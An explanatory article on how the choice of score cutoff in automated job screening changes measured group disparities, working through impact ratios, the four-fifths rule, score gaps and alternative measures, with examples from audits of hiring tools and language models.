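# How cutoff thresholds in automated screening create or hide group disparities

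## Scores, cutoffs and selection rates

Automated screening uses software to sort job applicants before anyone interviews them. A model scores each applicant on the information they supplied. Applicants who score at or above a cutoff pass, and the rest are rejected. When one group passes less often than another, American regulators and auditors usually express the gap by comparing the two pass rates. Those rates depend on both the scores and the cutoff, which people sometimes choose only because it is the middle of the scale.

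Screening comes early in hiring. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019), a review of what 18 vendors disclosed about their products, divides hiring into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (choosing whom to interview), interviewing, and selection (making offers).

### From application to rejection

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The paper gives enough detail to follow a single application through the screening process.

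An applicant screened through pymetrics played 12 or 16 short games that the company had designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics had already trained a model for the job she wanted, using the game play of at least 50 people doing that job as examples of what the employer was looking for. The model learned to distinguish them from random profiles in the company's database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those 50 or more people. The model gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1, and she received the label "recommend" if it was above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it was below. If she applied for another job through pymetrics within 330 days, the company used the same stored game play as input to that job's model.

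Employers decided what to do after seeing the label. On average, 41.8% of applications got "do not recommend", and Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because they reason that positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. This inference is reasonable, but their data include only scores and recommendations, not what recruiters did next. They also mention earlier work on smaller pools, in which candidates from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. A low score is probably close to final when thousands of people apply, but much less so when dozens do.

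Joseph Fuller of Harvard, quoted by WorkingNation, similarly worries about people who are 80% or 90% of the way to being qualified but are removed from the pool without any human assessment. Applicants have also taken this complaint to court. Eightfold sells software that scores candidates from 0 to 5, and the plaintiffs in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others unseen. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody disputes the score itself, but Eightfold says the allegations are without merit.

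### Who sets the cutoff, and how

The simplest cutoff is a fixed score, like the 0.5 at pymetrics. A vendor can supply it as a default, or an employer can choose its own. The number can be quite arbitrary. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a comparison of AI models that score CVs, counts a CV as fit at 50 or above because 50 is the midpoint of the scale, without calibrating it. The paper also uses scores from seven runs to measure how often a model's verdict changed from run to run at every whole-number cutoff from 5 to 95. Verdicts changed most at cutoffs where many CVs had scores close by (up to 6.0% of labels for the least consistent model) and seldom where few did. The number of scores near the cutoff matters in much the same way when the cutoff moves and the scores stay fixed. Raising it from 50 to 55 changes the outcome only for applicants who scored at least 50 but below 55, so the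 effect depends on how many applicants are in that range and which group they come from.

An employer with 50 interview slots ranks all applicants and takes the top 50, so the cutoff is the fiftieth person's score. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, distinguish eligibility standards, which fix the cutoff and let the share who pass vary, from limited capacity, which fixes the share and lets the cutoff vary. If the number of places is fixed instead of the share, selection becomes stricter as the pool grows. Fifty slots go to the top 25% of 200 applicants but the top 2.5% of 2,000, even if the employer never decided to be more selective.

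Coarse scores make it hard to shortlist a fixed number of candidates. If 80 people share the top score, an employer who wants the top 50 must either break the tie or let all 80 through. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of language models on anonymised CVs, takes the second approach. The models score each CV from 1 to 100, and every CV with the highest score for its job counts as a top candidate.

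Often nobody writes down the number of places. Built In describes recruiters using AI to sort the hundreds of applications that a single role may attract. A recruiter who reads down the ranked list until her interview schedule is full has set an unrecorded cutoff at the last name she read.

Bands, such as red, yellow and green, are several cutoffs. Some pymetrics clients preferred to split "recommend" into "recommend" and "highly recommend", which gave them three colours, and others had five tiers. In the three-colour version, the border between red and yellow is the old 0.5 cutoff, and the border between yellow and green is a second, higher one. The vendor sets the cutoffs to suit the client, and the recruiter then determines which one applies by deciding whether to review yellow candidates. At the average pass rate of 58.2%, a position with 2,404 applications would have about 1,400 people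 above the 0.5 cutoff. Few employers can interview that many people for one position, so a further cut has to follow, whether or not it is based on scores.

Responsibility for the cutoff is now in dispute in court. Job applicants are suing Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, over features that match applicants to jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued in November 2026 that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Workday had argued earlier that its AI cannot reject anyone automatically without the employer's participation. The court still let the age claims proceed as a group on a preliminary basis, pointing to two Workday tools that grade and recommend applicants, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).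 Indeed describes a similar division of work in its Smart Screening, which scores applicants on employer-defined criteria before they reach the employer's own tracking system.

Calculating a disparity requires only each group's scores and the cutoff, regardless of who is responsible for the disparity.

### Four numbers from 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 120 from group A and 80 from group B. A model scores them from 0 to 100, and the employer sets the cutoff at 55.

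| | Applicants | Pass | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Group B | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Everyone | 200 | 84 | 42% |

The *selection ratio* is the share of the whole pool that passes, here 84 out of 200, or 42%. It measures how strict the screen is. The *selection rate* is the share of one group that passes, here 50% for group A and 30% for group B.

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. For group B it is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.60, so members of group B pass 60% as often as members of group A. Group B has only 40% as many successful applicants as group A (24 against 60), but that figure is misleading because it also reflects group B's smaller number of applicants.

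The U.S. Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) define adverse impact as a "substantially different rate of selection" that works against a race, sex or ethnic group. The *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. In the example, 24 members of group B passed, and 32 would have had to pass for the ratio to reach 0.80. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC, which enforces job discrimination law, has moved to withdraw the guidelines.

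Adverse impact is measured by counting outcomes and does not depend on anyone's motives. Under the legal theory of *disparate impact*, an employer can be liable without intending to discriminate if its procedure produces an adverse impact that it cannot justify by business needs or could have avoided with an equally good alternative.

The impact ratio is based on a yes or no decision for each applicant, so it can't be calculated until someone has chosen a cutoff. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the four-fifths rule has no clear counterpart for systems that only rank people. Vendors of such systems may choose a cutoff and apply the rule there.

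The fourth number, the *score gap* (*d*), does not depend on a cutoff. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and their group's average. If group A averages 55, group B averages 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 10, then *d* = (55 − 50) / 10 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes gaps comparable across tests, since five points is a large gap on a test where nearly everyone scores within three points of the average and a small one on a test where scores range over hundreds of points.

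### Two groups on a normal curve

The worked examples from here on keep those averages and that spread, and assume that scores within each group follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. Most people score near the average, equally many score above and below it, and the number of people drops quickly further from it. About 68% of each group scores within one standard deviation of its average, and about 95% within two. Roughly two-thirds of applicants therefore score between 45 and 65 in group A, and between 40 and 60 in group B.

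The two bell curves overlap heavily. If one draws a member of each group at random, the member of group B has the higher score about 36 times in 100. A gap of half a standard deviation between the group averages is therefore a poor guide to how any two individuals compare.

What makes the normal curve convenient is that the average and the standard deviation fix everything else. To find a group's selection rate, subtract the cutoff from the group's average, divide by the standard deviation, and look up what share of a standard normal curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) lies below the result. Lu and Smits use the same formula, which in symbols is

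selection rate = Φ((average − cutoff) / standard deviation),

where Φ stands for the looked-up share. With the cutoff at 55, group A gives (55 − 55)/10 = 0, and half of the curve lies below 0, so 50% pass. Group B gives (50 − 55)/10 = −0.5, and 30.9% of the curve lies below that. The impact ratio is 0.62. The 200 applicants above came out at 0.60 because 80 real people never fall exactly along a curve; the formula would have had 24.7 of them pass.

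Real scores are less tidy than those in this example. A score that must lie between 0 and 1 cannot fully follow a normal curve, a scale from 0 to 5 may bunch people together, and one group's scores may spread more widely than another's. The example leaves out these complications so that only the cutoff can change the impact ratio. The two groups are also the same size, which does not affect either group's selection rate but does affect the selection ratio. At a cutoff of 55, the selection ratio is about 40%, the midpoint of the groups' selection rates of 50% and 30.9%.

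Another condition is that the same cutoff applies to everybody. An employer could eliminate the gap in pass rates by taking the top 10% of each group. The US Employment Service once did something similar when it reported results on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within ethnic groups. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited it.

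Suppose an auditor tests this system at a cutoff of 55 and correctly reports an impact ratio of 0.62. That ratio depends on the cutoff as well as the half-standard-deviation gap between the groups. The employer could have chosen a cutoff of 45 or 70 instead, which would have changed the ratio even with the same applicants and model.

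## How moving the cutoff changes the impact ratio

With a cutoff of 45, the employer in the running example passes 84.1% of group A and 69.1% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. With a cutoff of 70, the pass rates are 6.7% and 2.3%, and the ratio is 0.34.

| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.90 |
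| 45 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 69.1% | 50.0% | 0.72 |
| 55 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 60 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| 65 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| 70 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |

The highest whole-number cutoff that satisfies the rule is 46, where the ratio is 0.803. At 47 it is 0.784. The next section covers measures that compare the groups' failure rates or their odds of passing, which change differently as the cutoff moves.

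### The ratio as a function of the cutoff

When both groups have the same standard deviation, the impact ratio depends only on the score gap *d* and on *z*, the number of standard deviations from group A's average up to the cutoff. A cutoff of 65 gives *z* = (65 − 55)/10 = 1, and a cutoff below group A's average gives a negative *z*.

The share of group A that passes is 1 − Φ(*z*), the part of the bell curve above *z*. Group B's average lies *d* standard deviations lower, so the same cutoff is *z* + *d* standard deviations above it, and group B passes at 1 − Φ(*z* + *d*). Dividing one by the other gives

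impact ratio = [1 − Φ(*z* + *d*)] / [1 − Φ(*z*)].

Two tests with the same *d* that pass the same share of group A produce the same ratio, even if one is marked out of 100 and the other out of 1,600. It is therefore often easier to start from group A's selection rate *p* than from the cutoff. Group B's selection rate is the share of the curve above *z* + *d*, where *z* is the value that a share *p* of the curve exceeds.

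If scores are normally distributed with *d* = 0.5 and a strict employer passes 10% of group A, the cutoff is 1.282 standard deviations above group A's mean, or 67.8 on the running example's scale. The same cutoff is 1.782 standard deviations above group B's mean, so 3.74% of group B passes. The impact ratio is 3.74/10, or 0.37.

If half of group A passes, *z* is 0 and the ratio is 0.62, as before. If 90% of group A passes, the cutoff is 1.282 standard deviations below group A's average. Adding 0.5 to −1.282 gives −0.782, and 78.3% of the curve lies above that point. The ratio is therefore 0.87, which is above the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8, even though the half-standard-deviation gap is the same one that gave 0.37.

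### The published table and its errors

Personnel psychologists have had tables for this calculation since the 1990s. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009) merged two earlier ones into a single table in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*. An employer can use it before anyone applies, with a rough estimate of *d* from the test's manual or the last round of hiring. The table assumes normally distributed scores and strict top-down selection. Each column fixes group A's selection rate, which the chapter calls the majority group's selection ratio. An extract follows, with one column added.

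| *d* | 1% (printed) | 1% (recomputed) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

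The ratios in the printed 1% column are all multiples of 0.1 because Sackett and colleagues divided selection rates that they had already rounded to three decimals. At *d* = 0.5, group B passes at 0.235%, which they rounded to 0.002, giving a ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.24. In one row, *d* = 0.1, the rounding makes the ratio appear to meet the four-fifths threshold exactly, but the correct value is 0.76. Elsewhere in the extract, the printed figures are within 0.01 of the exact ones. For instance, the 0.38 in the 10% column should be 0.37, and rounding *z* to 1.28 first gives the printed figure.

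The chapter's commentary correctly says that the impact ratio (AIR) rises with the selection rate (SR), but it mistakenly adds that "at a given SR, the AIR increases as *d* increases." In the table, the ratio falls as *d* increases, from 0.92 at *d* = 0.1 to 0.32 at *d* = 1.0 in the 50% column. A reader who relied on that sentence alone would conclude that wider score gaps are safer.

The formula also gives the largest score gap *d* that the four-fifths rule allows. At that limit, group B's pass rate is exactly 0.8 times *p*, group A's pass rate. If half of group A passes, at least 40% of group B must pass. Since 40% of a standard normal curve lies above 0.253, *d* can be at most about 0.25. The same steps give the limit for other values of *p*.

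| Group A's selection rate | Group B's rate at the limit | Largest *d* that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.12 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 60% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.70 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1.51 |

On the running example's scale, an employer who passes 10% of group A meets the four-fifths rule with a gap of up to about one point between the group averages, while one who passes 90% meets it with a gap of up to seven. A system with a *d* of 0.2 meets the rule if at least about 36% of group A pass, and one with a *d* of 0.5 meets it if at least 81% do.

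An employer who fails the rule could try to shrink *d* instead of lowering the cutoff, and the usual suggestion is to add a second test on which the groups differ less. This helps less than people expect. Averaging a test with a *d* of 1.0 and an uncorrelated test with a *d* of 0 gives a *d* of 0.71, because averaging also narrows the spread of the combined score, and *d* is the gap divided by that spread. Sackett and colleagues report that many of their colleagues would guess 0.5. Averaging the first test with four tests that have a *d* of 0, all uncorrelated, brings *d* down to 0.45. With half of group A passing, that raises the impact ratio from 0.32 to about 0.65, still well short of 0.80.

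The same arithmetic applies to systems that have passed an audit. Bommasani and colleagues give overall pass rates of 58.3% for White and 52.5% for Black applicants at the pymetrics cutoff of 0.5, a ratio of 0.90. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, those rates imply a *d* of about 0.15. If a client interviewed only applicants in a "highly recommend" tier that contained 10% of White applicants, the same *d* would give a ratio of about 0.77.

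Bommasani and colleagues leave out the extra tiers because they study rejections at 0.5, which the tiers don't affect. The tiers do matter when a client never gets to the candidates who are only "recommended". The 0.77 is only an extrapolation. The two pass rates pool many positions and models, and scores between 0 and 1 may not follow a normal curve near the top.

### Why the ratio falls

A stricter cutoff removes people from both groups, so the direction in which the impact ratio moves depends on which group loses a larger share of its passing members. Suppose each group has 10,000 members. At a cutoff of 55, 5,000 members of group A and 3,085 members of group B pass. At a cutoff of 56, 4,602 and 2,743 pass. Group A loses more people, 398 against 342, but group B loses a larger share of those who were passing, 11.1% against 8.0%, so the ratio drops from 0.617 to 0.596.

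Those percentages approximate the *hazard rate*. In survival studies, this is the risk of dying in the next moment among people still alive. Here it is the share of people still above the cutoff who fall below it when it rises by a small step, divided by the size of that step. For a group with density *f* (the height of its score curve) and share *S* still above the cutoff, the hazard rate *h* is *f*/*S*.

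The logarithm of the impact ratio is the logarithm of group B's passing share minus the logarithm of group A's. As the cutoff rises, the logarithm of each share falls at exactly that group's hazard rate. Subtracting,

slope of log(impact ratio) = *h*(A) − *h*(B).

The ratio therefore falls wherever group B has the higher hazard rate and rises wherever group A does. At a cutoff of 55, the hazard rates are 0.080 per point for group A and 0.114 for group B, so the ratio is falling by about 3.4% per point, which agrees with the headcount above.

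With normal scores and equal spreads, group B always has the higher hazard rate. This is because a normal curve's hazard rate keeps rising, and group B's average is *d* standard deviations below group A's, so the same cutoff falls further along group B's curve. For example, 32% of the people above the average are also more than one standard deviation above it, but only 14% of those are more than two above, and only 6% of those are more than three above. Raising the cutoff therefore removes a larger share of group B's remaining candidates than of group A's, and a strict enough cutoff will fail the four-fifths rule for any *d* above zero.

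Whether the impact ratio keeps falling as the cutoff rises depends on the shape of the score curve. If the upper tail is exponential, the hazard rate is constant, and two groups with the same curve but different averages have the same impact ratio at every cutoff in the tail. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the hazard rate declines and the ratio climbs back towards 1. The ratio keeps falling only when the tail is thinner, and scores near the middle of the range are weak evidence about how the top 1% are distributed.

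### When the spreads differ

The pattern can fail when the two groups' scores have different standard deviations, even if both groups are normally distributed. For example, group A might still have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, while group B has a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 13. Measured from group A's mean in units of group A's standard deviation, group A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

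| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate / A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 84.1% | 73.1% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 69.1% | 59.1% | 0.86 |
| 55 | 50.0% | 43.9% | 0.88 |
| 60 | 30.9% | 29.5% | 0.96 |
| 65 | 15.9% | 17.8% | 1.12 |
| 70 | 6.7% | 9.5% | 1.43 |

Group B has a lower pass rate than group A at a cutoff of 55 and a higher one at 65. The two rates are equal at a cutoff of about 61.7, where a quarter of each group passes. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so above that cutoff it is group A's rate divided by group B's. At 70 it is 6.7/9.5, or 0.70, and an auditor would report adverse impact against group A, even though group A has the higher average score.

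The impact ratio turns because of the groups' hazard rates, the share of remaining members each group loses as the cutoff rises. Group B's scores are more spread out, so from a cutoff of about 50 up it loses a smaller share at each step than group A does. Group B's lower average reduces its pass rate at every cutoff, but above 61.7 its wider spread raises the rate by more. If group B's scores had been less spread out than group A's, the ratio would have fallen faster at strict cutoffs than the published table predicts.

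An analyst who knew only *d* would mispredict the impact ratio in this case. With the two spreads pooled, *d* is 0.17, and for a 10% selection rate in group A the equal-spread formula predicts a ratio of about 0.73 against group B. The actual selection rates at that cutoff are 10% for group A and 12.7% for group B, a ratio of 0.79. At a 50% rate, the formula predicts 0.86 and the actual ratio is 0.88. The error is small in the middle of the range and grows towards the low selection rates used in competitive hiring.

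Equal average scores don't guarantee equal pass rates either. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) raises this objection to a definition of parity that requires only that two groups have the same average score. In its example, one set of scores yields equal pass rates at a cutoff of 0.49 and unequal ones at 0.55.

Parity at every cutoff is a much stronger requirement than parity at one. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) shows that identical score distributions for the two groups are sufficient. They are also necessary, since two groups that pass at the same rate at every possible cutoff must have the same share of people in every score range. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) describes decision trees trained towards this goal, with an adjustable penalty on any link between score and group. Across five combinations of dataset and group, a stronger penalty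 reduced both the gap in selection rates and how much that gap varied between cutoffs.

### Coarse scores

So far we have assumed that the cutoff could be any score. A system that rates applicants in whole numbers from 1 to 5 has only four cutoffs that reject anyone, and everybody with the same rating passes or fails together. As the cutoff moves, the impact ratio therefore jumps from one value to the next.

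If the running example's scores are rounded to the nearest ten (with group B again averaging 50 with a standard deviation of 10), a cutoff of 60 admits everyone whose unrounded score was at least 55. It passes 40% of the pool, with an impact ratio of 0.62. The next cutoff down, 50, passes 77%, with a ratio of 0.82. No cutoff passes half the applicants, so an employer who wants to interview half can take everyone rated 60 or above and draw lots among those rated 50, which gives a ratio of 0.69.

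Selecting the top half of the pool by unrounded score would have given an impact ratio of 0.67. The lottery does slightly better for group B because it gives applicants with the same rounded score an equal chance, whereas their unrounded scores would have put more of group A at the front of the tie.

Ties can also be used to test for disparities. For each job, *Small Changes, Big Impact* uses 41 versions of the same CV, one neutral and 40 with added sociocultural markers. Their job-relevant content is identical, so all 41 should tie for the top score, and every group should reach the shortlist for every job. The shortlist takes only CVs with the top score, so losing one point out of 100 counts as a complete miss. This is the strictest cutoff the scale permits, and it makes small scoring differences look as large as possible.

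### GPT-3.5 and 801 teaching applicants

The clearest demonstration on real applications comes from *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024). In early 2024 the researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had supplied a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. Of these, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. As far as the researchers knew, the district used no algorithm.

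For each applicant, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a job description, the résumé and an interview transcript. They asked for a written summary, ratings of experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They then converted the overall rating into a pass or a rejection using cutoffs of 3, 4 and 5, and calculated the impact ratios at each cutoff. Researchers assigned the race and gender labels from the videos, since the applicants had not reported either.

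At a cutoff of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants, and women passed more often than men. At 4, White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, and men and women passed at nearly the same rate. At 3, pass rates were nearly equal across both race and gender.

Taken at face value, the three results imply that Black applicants received proportionally more 5s, fewer 4s and more 3s than White applicants, because they were ahead at a cutoff of 5, behind at 4 and level at 3. Their ratings were more spread out, so the gap changed direction for the same reason as it did with the two unequal bell curves above.

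The reversal may be partly or wholly due to chance, a problem discussed in a later section. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, and Gaebler and colleagues call the estimates imprecise. There were only about 80 Hispanic applicants, and if they had received 5s at the overall rate, about 18 would have passed at the top cutoff.

The paper also misprints the ratings. It reports that 23% of applicants received a 5, 57% a 4, 25% a 3 and 5% a 2, which adds up to 110%. If a single figure is ten points too high, a cutoff of 4 passed between 70% and 80% of the pool, so that cutoff was lenient and the cutoff of 5 was fairly strict.

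Neither result shows by itself that the model was biased, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications. To separate the two explanations, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed only the name, pronouns and other identifying details. On average, the eight models they tested rated the versions with women's names moderately higher than those with men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones. The names are therefore unlikely to explain the White applicants' lead at a cutoff of 4 in the real pool. Removing names and pronouns altogether also barely changed the impact ratios.

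The study appeared in a journal the following year as Gaebler and colleagues (2025), *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, and again generally found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. Its *Supplemental Material* repeats the analysis at cutoffs of 3, 4 and 5 for eleven models available by July 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost all of the models could raise a problem under the four-fifths rule at one or more of these cutoffs. The ratios differed a great deal between models, and Gaebler and colleagues attributed much of this to "severity", meaning that some models generally give lower ratings than others.

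Comparing models at a common cutoff is complicated because some score more generously than others. A cutoff of 4 passes a larger share of applicants with a generous model than with a severe one, so an auditor who tests both at 4 is testing one leniently and the other strictly. In the extreme case, Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5. Its impact ratio at that cutoff was therefore zero, which reflects how rarely the model gave 5s as much as how it treated the groups.

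The supplement also applies every cutoff from 2 to 5 to the altered applications, where qualifications are equal by construction. The gaps in pass rates were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cutoffs. Even a constant gap would lower the impact ratio more at high cutoffs, because fewer applicants pass. A three-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.97 when the pass rates are 95% and 92%, but 0.87 when they are 23% and 20%.

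### Newer models, mostly at one cutoff

The models in that study are long out of date, and tests of newer ones have seldom varied the cutoff. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, asking each for a one-word yes or no on whether to call a candidate back. The answers show only which side of a model's implicit cutoff each candidate fell on. Without scores, there is no way to tell how the results would change at a stricter cutoff.

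*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that act on applications, reports impact ratios for 34 combinations of model and task. In the one combination below 0.80, an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. Under the equal-spread formula, those rates imply a *d* of 0.37. With the same *d*, an agent that passed 90% of the favoured group would have a ratio of 0.91, and one that passed 10% would have a ratio of 0.49. The paper treats the 0.774 ratio as a screening statistic from 24 synthetic profiles, so these numbers illustrate how much the ratio depends on the agent's strictness and shouldn't be used as estimates of its bias.

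A small change in the cutoff can move a tool from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a paper by the vendor Eightfold, reports a lowest impact ratio by race of 0.774 for GPT-4o, 0.809 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.957 for Eightfold's own Match Score. Only GPT-4o falls below the rule's 0.80 threshold. If scores were normally distributed and the racial group with the highest pass rate had been passing at 50%, lowering the cutoff until 57% of that group passed would have raised GPT-4o's ratio to 0.80.

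Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, vary the standard for judging the impact ratio while keeping the cutoff fixed. They reanalyse an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates for real job descriptions, and they compare Black and white men among the top 50. For one model, GritLM, the impact ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1.0 between rankings, and it was below 0.80 in 55% of them. Lowering the limit for calling a result discriminatory from 0.80 to 0.666 reduced the share of rankings below the limit to 21%. The ratio itself can change just as much when an employer shortlists 10 or 200 people instead of 50.

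Differences in cutoff strictness may explain part of the disagreement in this literature. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment on about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for otherwise matched applications, and the average estimate was higher for the male versions in every comparison. They note that studies conflict on both the size and the direction of the gaps, and they point to differences in models, tasks and prompts. Strictness is another possible cause when studies report pass rates, because if two groups' scores have unequal spreads, the group with the higher pass rate on a top-half shortlist can have the lower one on a top-tenth shortlist.

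A few researchers have routinely tested more than one cutoff. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, trained 9,702 models on the records of 2,501 applicants for service jobs. They had each model output a probability instead of a pass-or-fail decision, then calculated impact ratios with the top 50% passing and again with the top 10%. They chose the 10% cutoff to represent a more competitive stage of hiring, where they reasoned that ratios are more likely to violate the four-fifths rule. Once a model has produced probabilities, calculating ratios at a second cutoff requires no new data or retraining.

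## Why measures of the same gap disagree

The impact ratio divides one group's pass rate by the other's. An auditor could instead divide the failure rates, subtract one pass rate from the other, or compare the groups' odds of passing, meaning the number who pass for each one who fails (4 to 1 if 80% pass). The table shows all four measures for the running example, where the group averages are half a standard deviation apart, at cutoffs that pass 10%, 50% and 90% of group A.

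| | Cutoff 67.8 | Cutoff 55 | Cutoff 42.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A passes | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Group B passes | 3.7% | 30.9% | 78.3% |
| Impact ratio (B's pass rate / A's) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Failure ratio (B's failure rate / A's) | 1.07 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Difference in pass rates | 6.3 points | 19.1 points | 11.7 points |
| Odds ratio (A's odds / B's) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Equal treatment would give 1 for each ratio and 0 for the difference. The lenient cutoff of 42.2 is the fairest of the three by the impact ratio. The strict cutoff of 67.8 is the fairest by both the failure ratio and the difference, and the cutoff of 55 is the fairest by the odds ratio.

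### How each measure moves

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the employer lowers the cutoff from 55 to 42.2. Passes rise from 500 to 900 in group A and from 309 to 783 in group B. The increase is proportionally larger in group B, so the impact ratio rises. Failures drop by 80% in group A, from 500 to 100, but by only 69% in group B, from 691 to 217, so the failure ratio worsens. The people who still fail are the lowest scorers, and group B has more than twice as many of them.

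How the difference in pass rates changes when the cutoff moves depends on how many people in each group score near it. Below 52.5, the midpoint between the two averages, group B has more people at each score, so raising the cutoff by a point fails more of group B and widens the difference. Above 52.5, group A has more people at each score, so raising the cutoff narrows the difference. The difference is largest at 52.5, where 59.9% of group A and 40.1% of group B pass, 19.7 points apart. If a strict cutoff passes only 10% of group A, the difference cannot exceed 10 points, even if nobody in group B passes.

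The odds ratio is lowest (2.23) at the same midpoint and rises in both directions, reaching 4.3 when 1% of group A passes. When almost nobody passes, a group's odds nearly equal its pass rate, so the odds ratio is close to the inverse of the impact ratio. When almost everybody passes, it is close to the failure ratio. If both groups' scores followed logistic distributions (bell-shaped, with heavier tails than the normal) with equal spreads, the odds ratio would be the same at every cutoff.

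### Scanlan's rule

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who specialises in discrimination statistics, has argued since 1987 that regulators misread these patterns. His rule is that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, and the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) illustrates this with four imaginary employers who recruit for similar jobs from the same labour market. Employers 1 to 4 hire 20%, 40%, 70% and 80% of the advantaged group, and 9.0%, 22.6%, 51.0% and 63.4% of the disadvantaged group, respectively. The four measures rank them as follows.

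| Measure | Largest to smallest disparity |
|---|---|
| Ratio of hiring rates | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Difference in percentage points | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| Odds ratio | 1, 4, 2, 3 |

The last two rankings are exact opposites because, when the two groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, both measures depend only on how far the cutoff is from the midpoint between the averages. Scanlan generated all four pairs of rates from a score gap of 0.5, so the rankings reflect only how many people each employer hired. He calls it absurd to find one employer more likely to be biased in hiring and another more likely to be biased in rejecting, since every applicant not hired is rejected.

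Scanlan's main real-world case is mortgage lending. In 1994, federal agencies warned lenders that they could be liable for needlessly strict criteria that disqualified minority applicants at higher rates. Relaxing the criteria tends to shrink the relative gap in approval rates but widen the relative gap in rejection rates, and regulators kept comparing rejection rates. Scanlan concluded in *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, a 2012 *Amstat News* article, that regulators therefore saw the lenders who had complied most as the most discriminatory. The article argues from a hypothetical test and gives no approval or rejection rates for any lender, so it shows only that this could happen.

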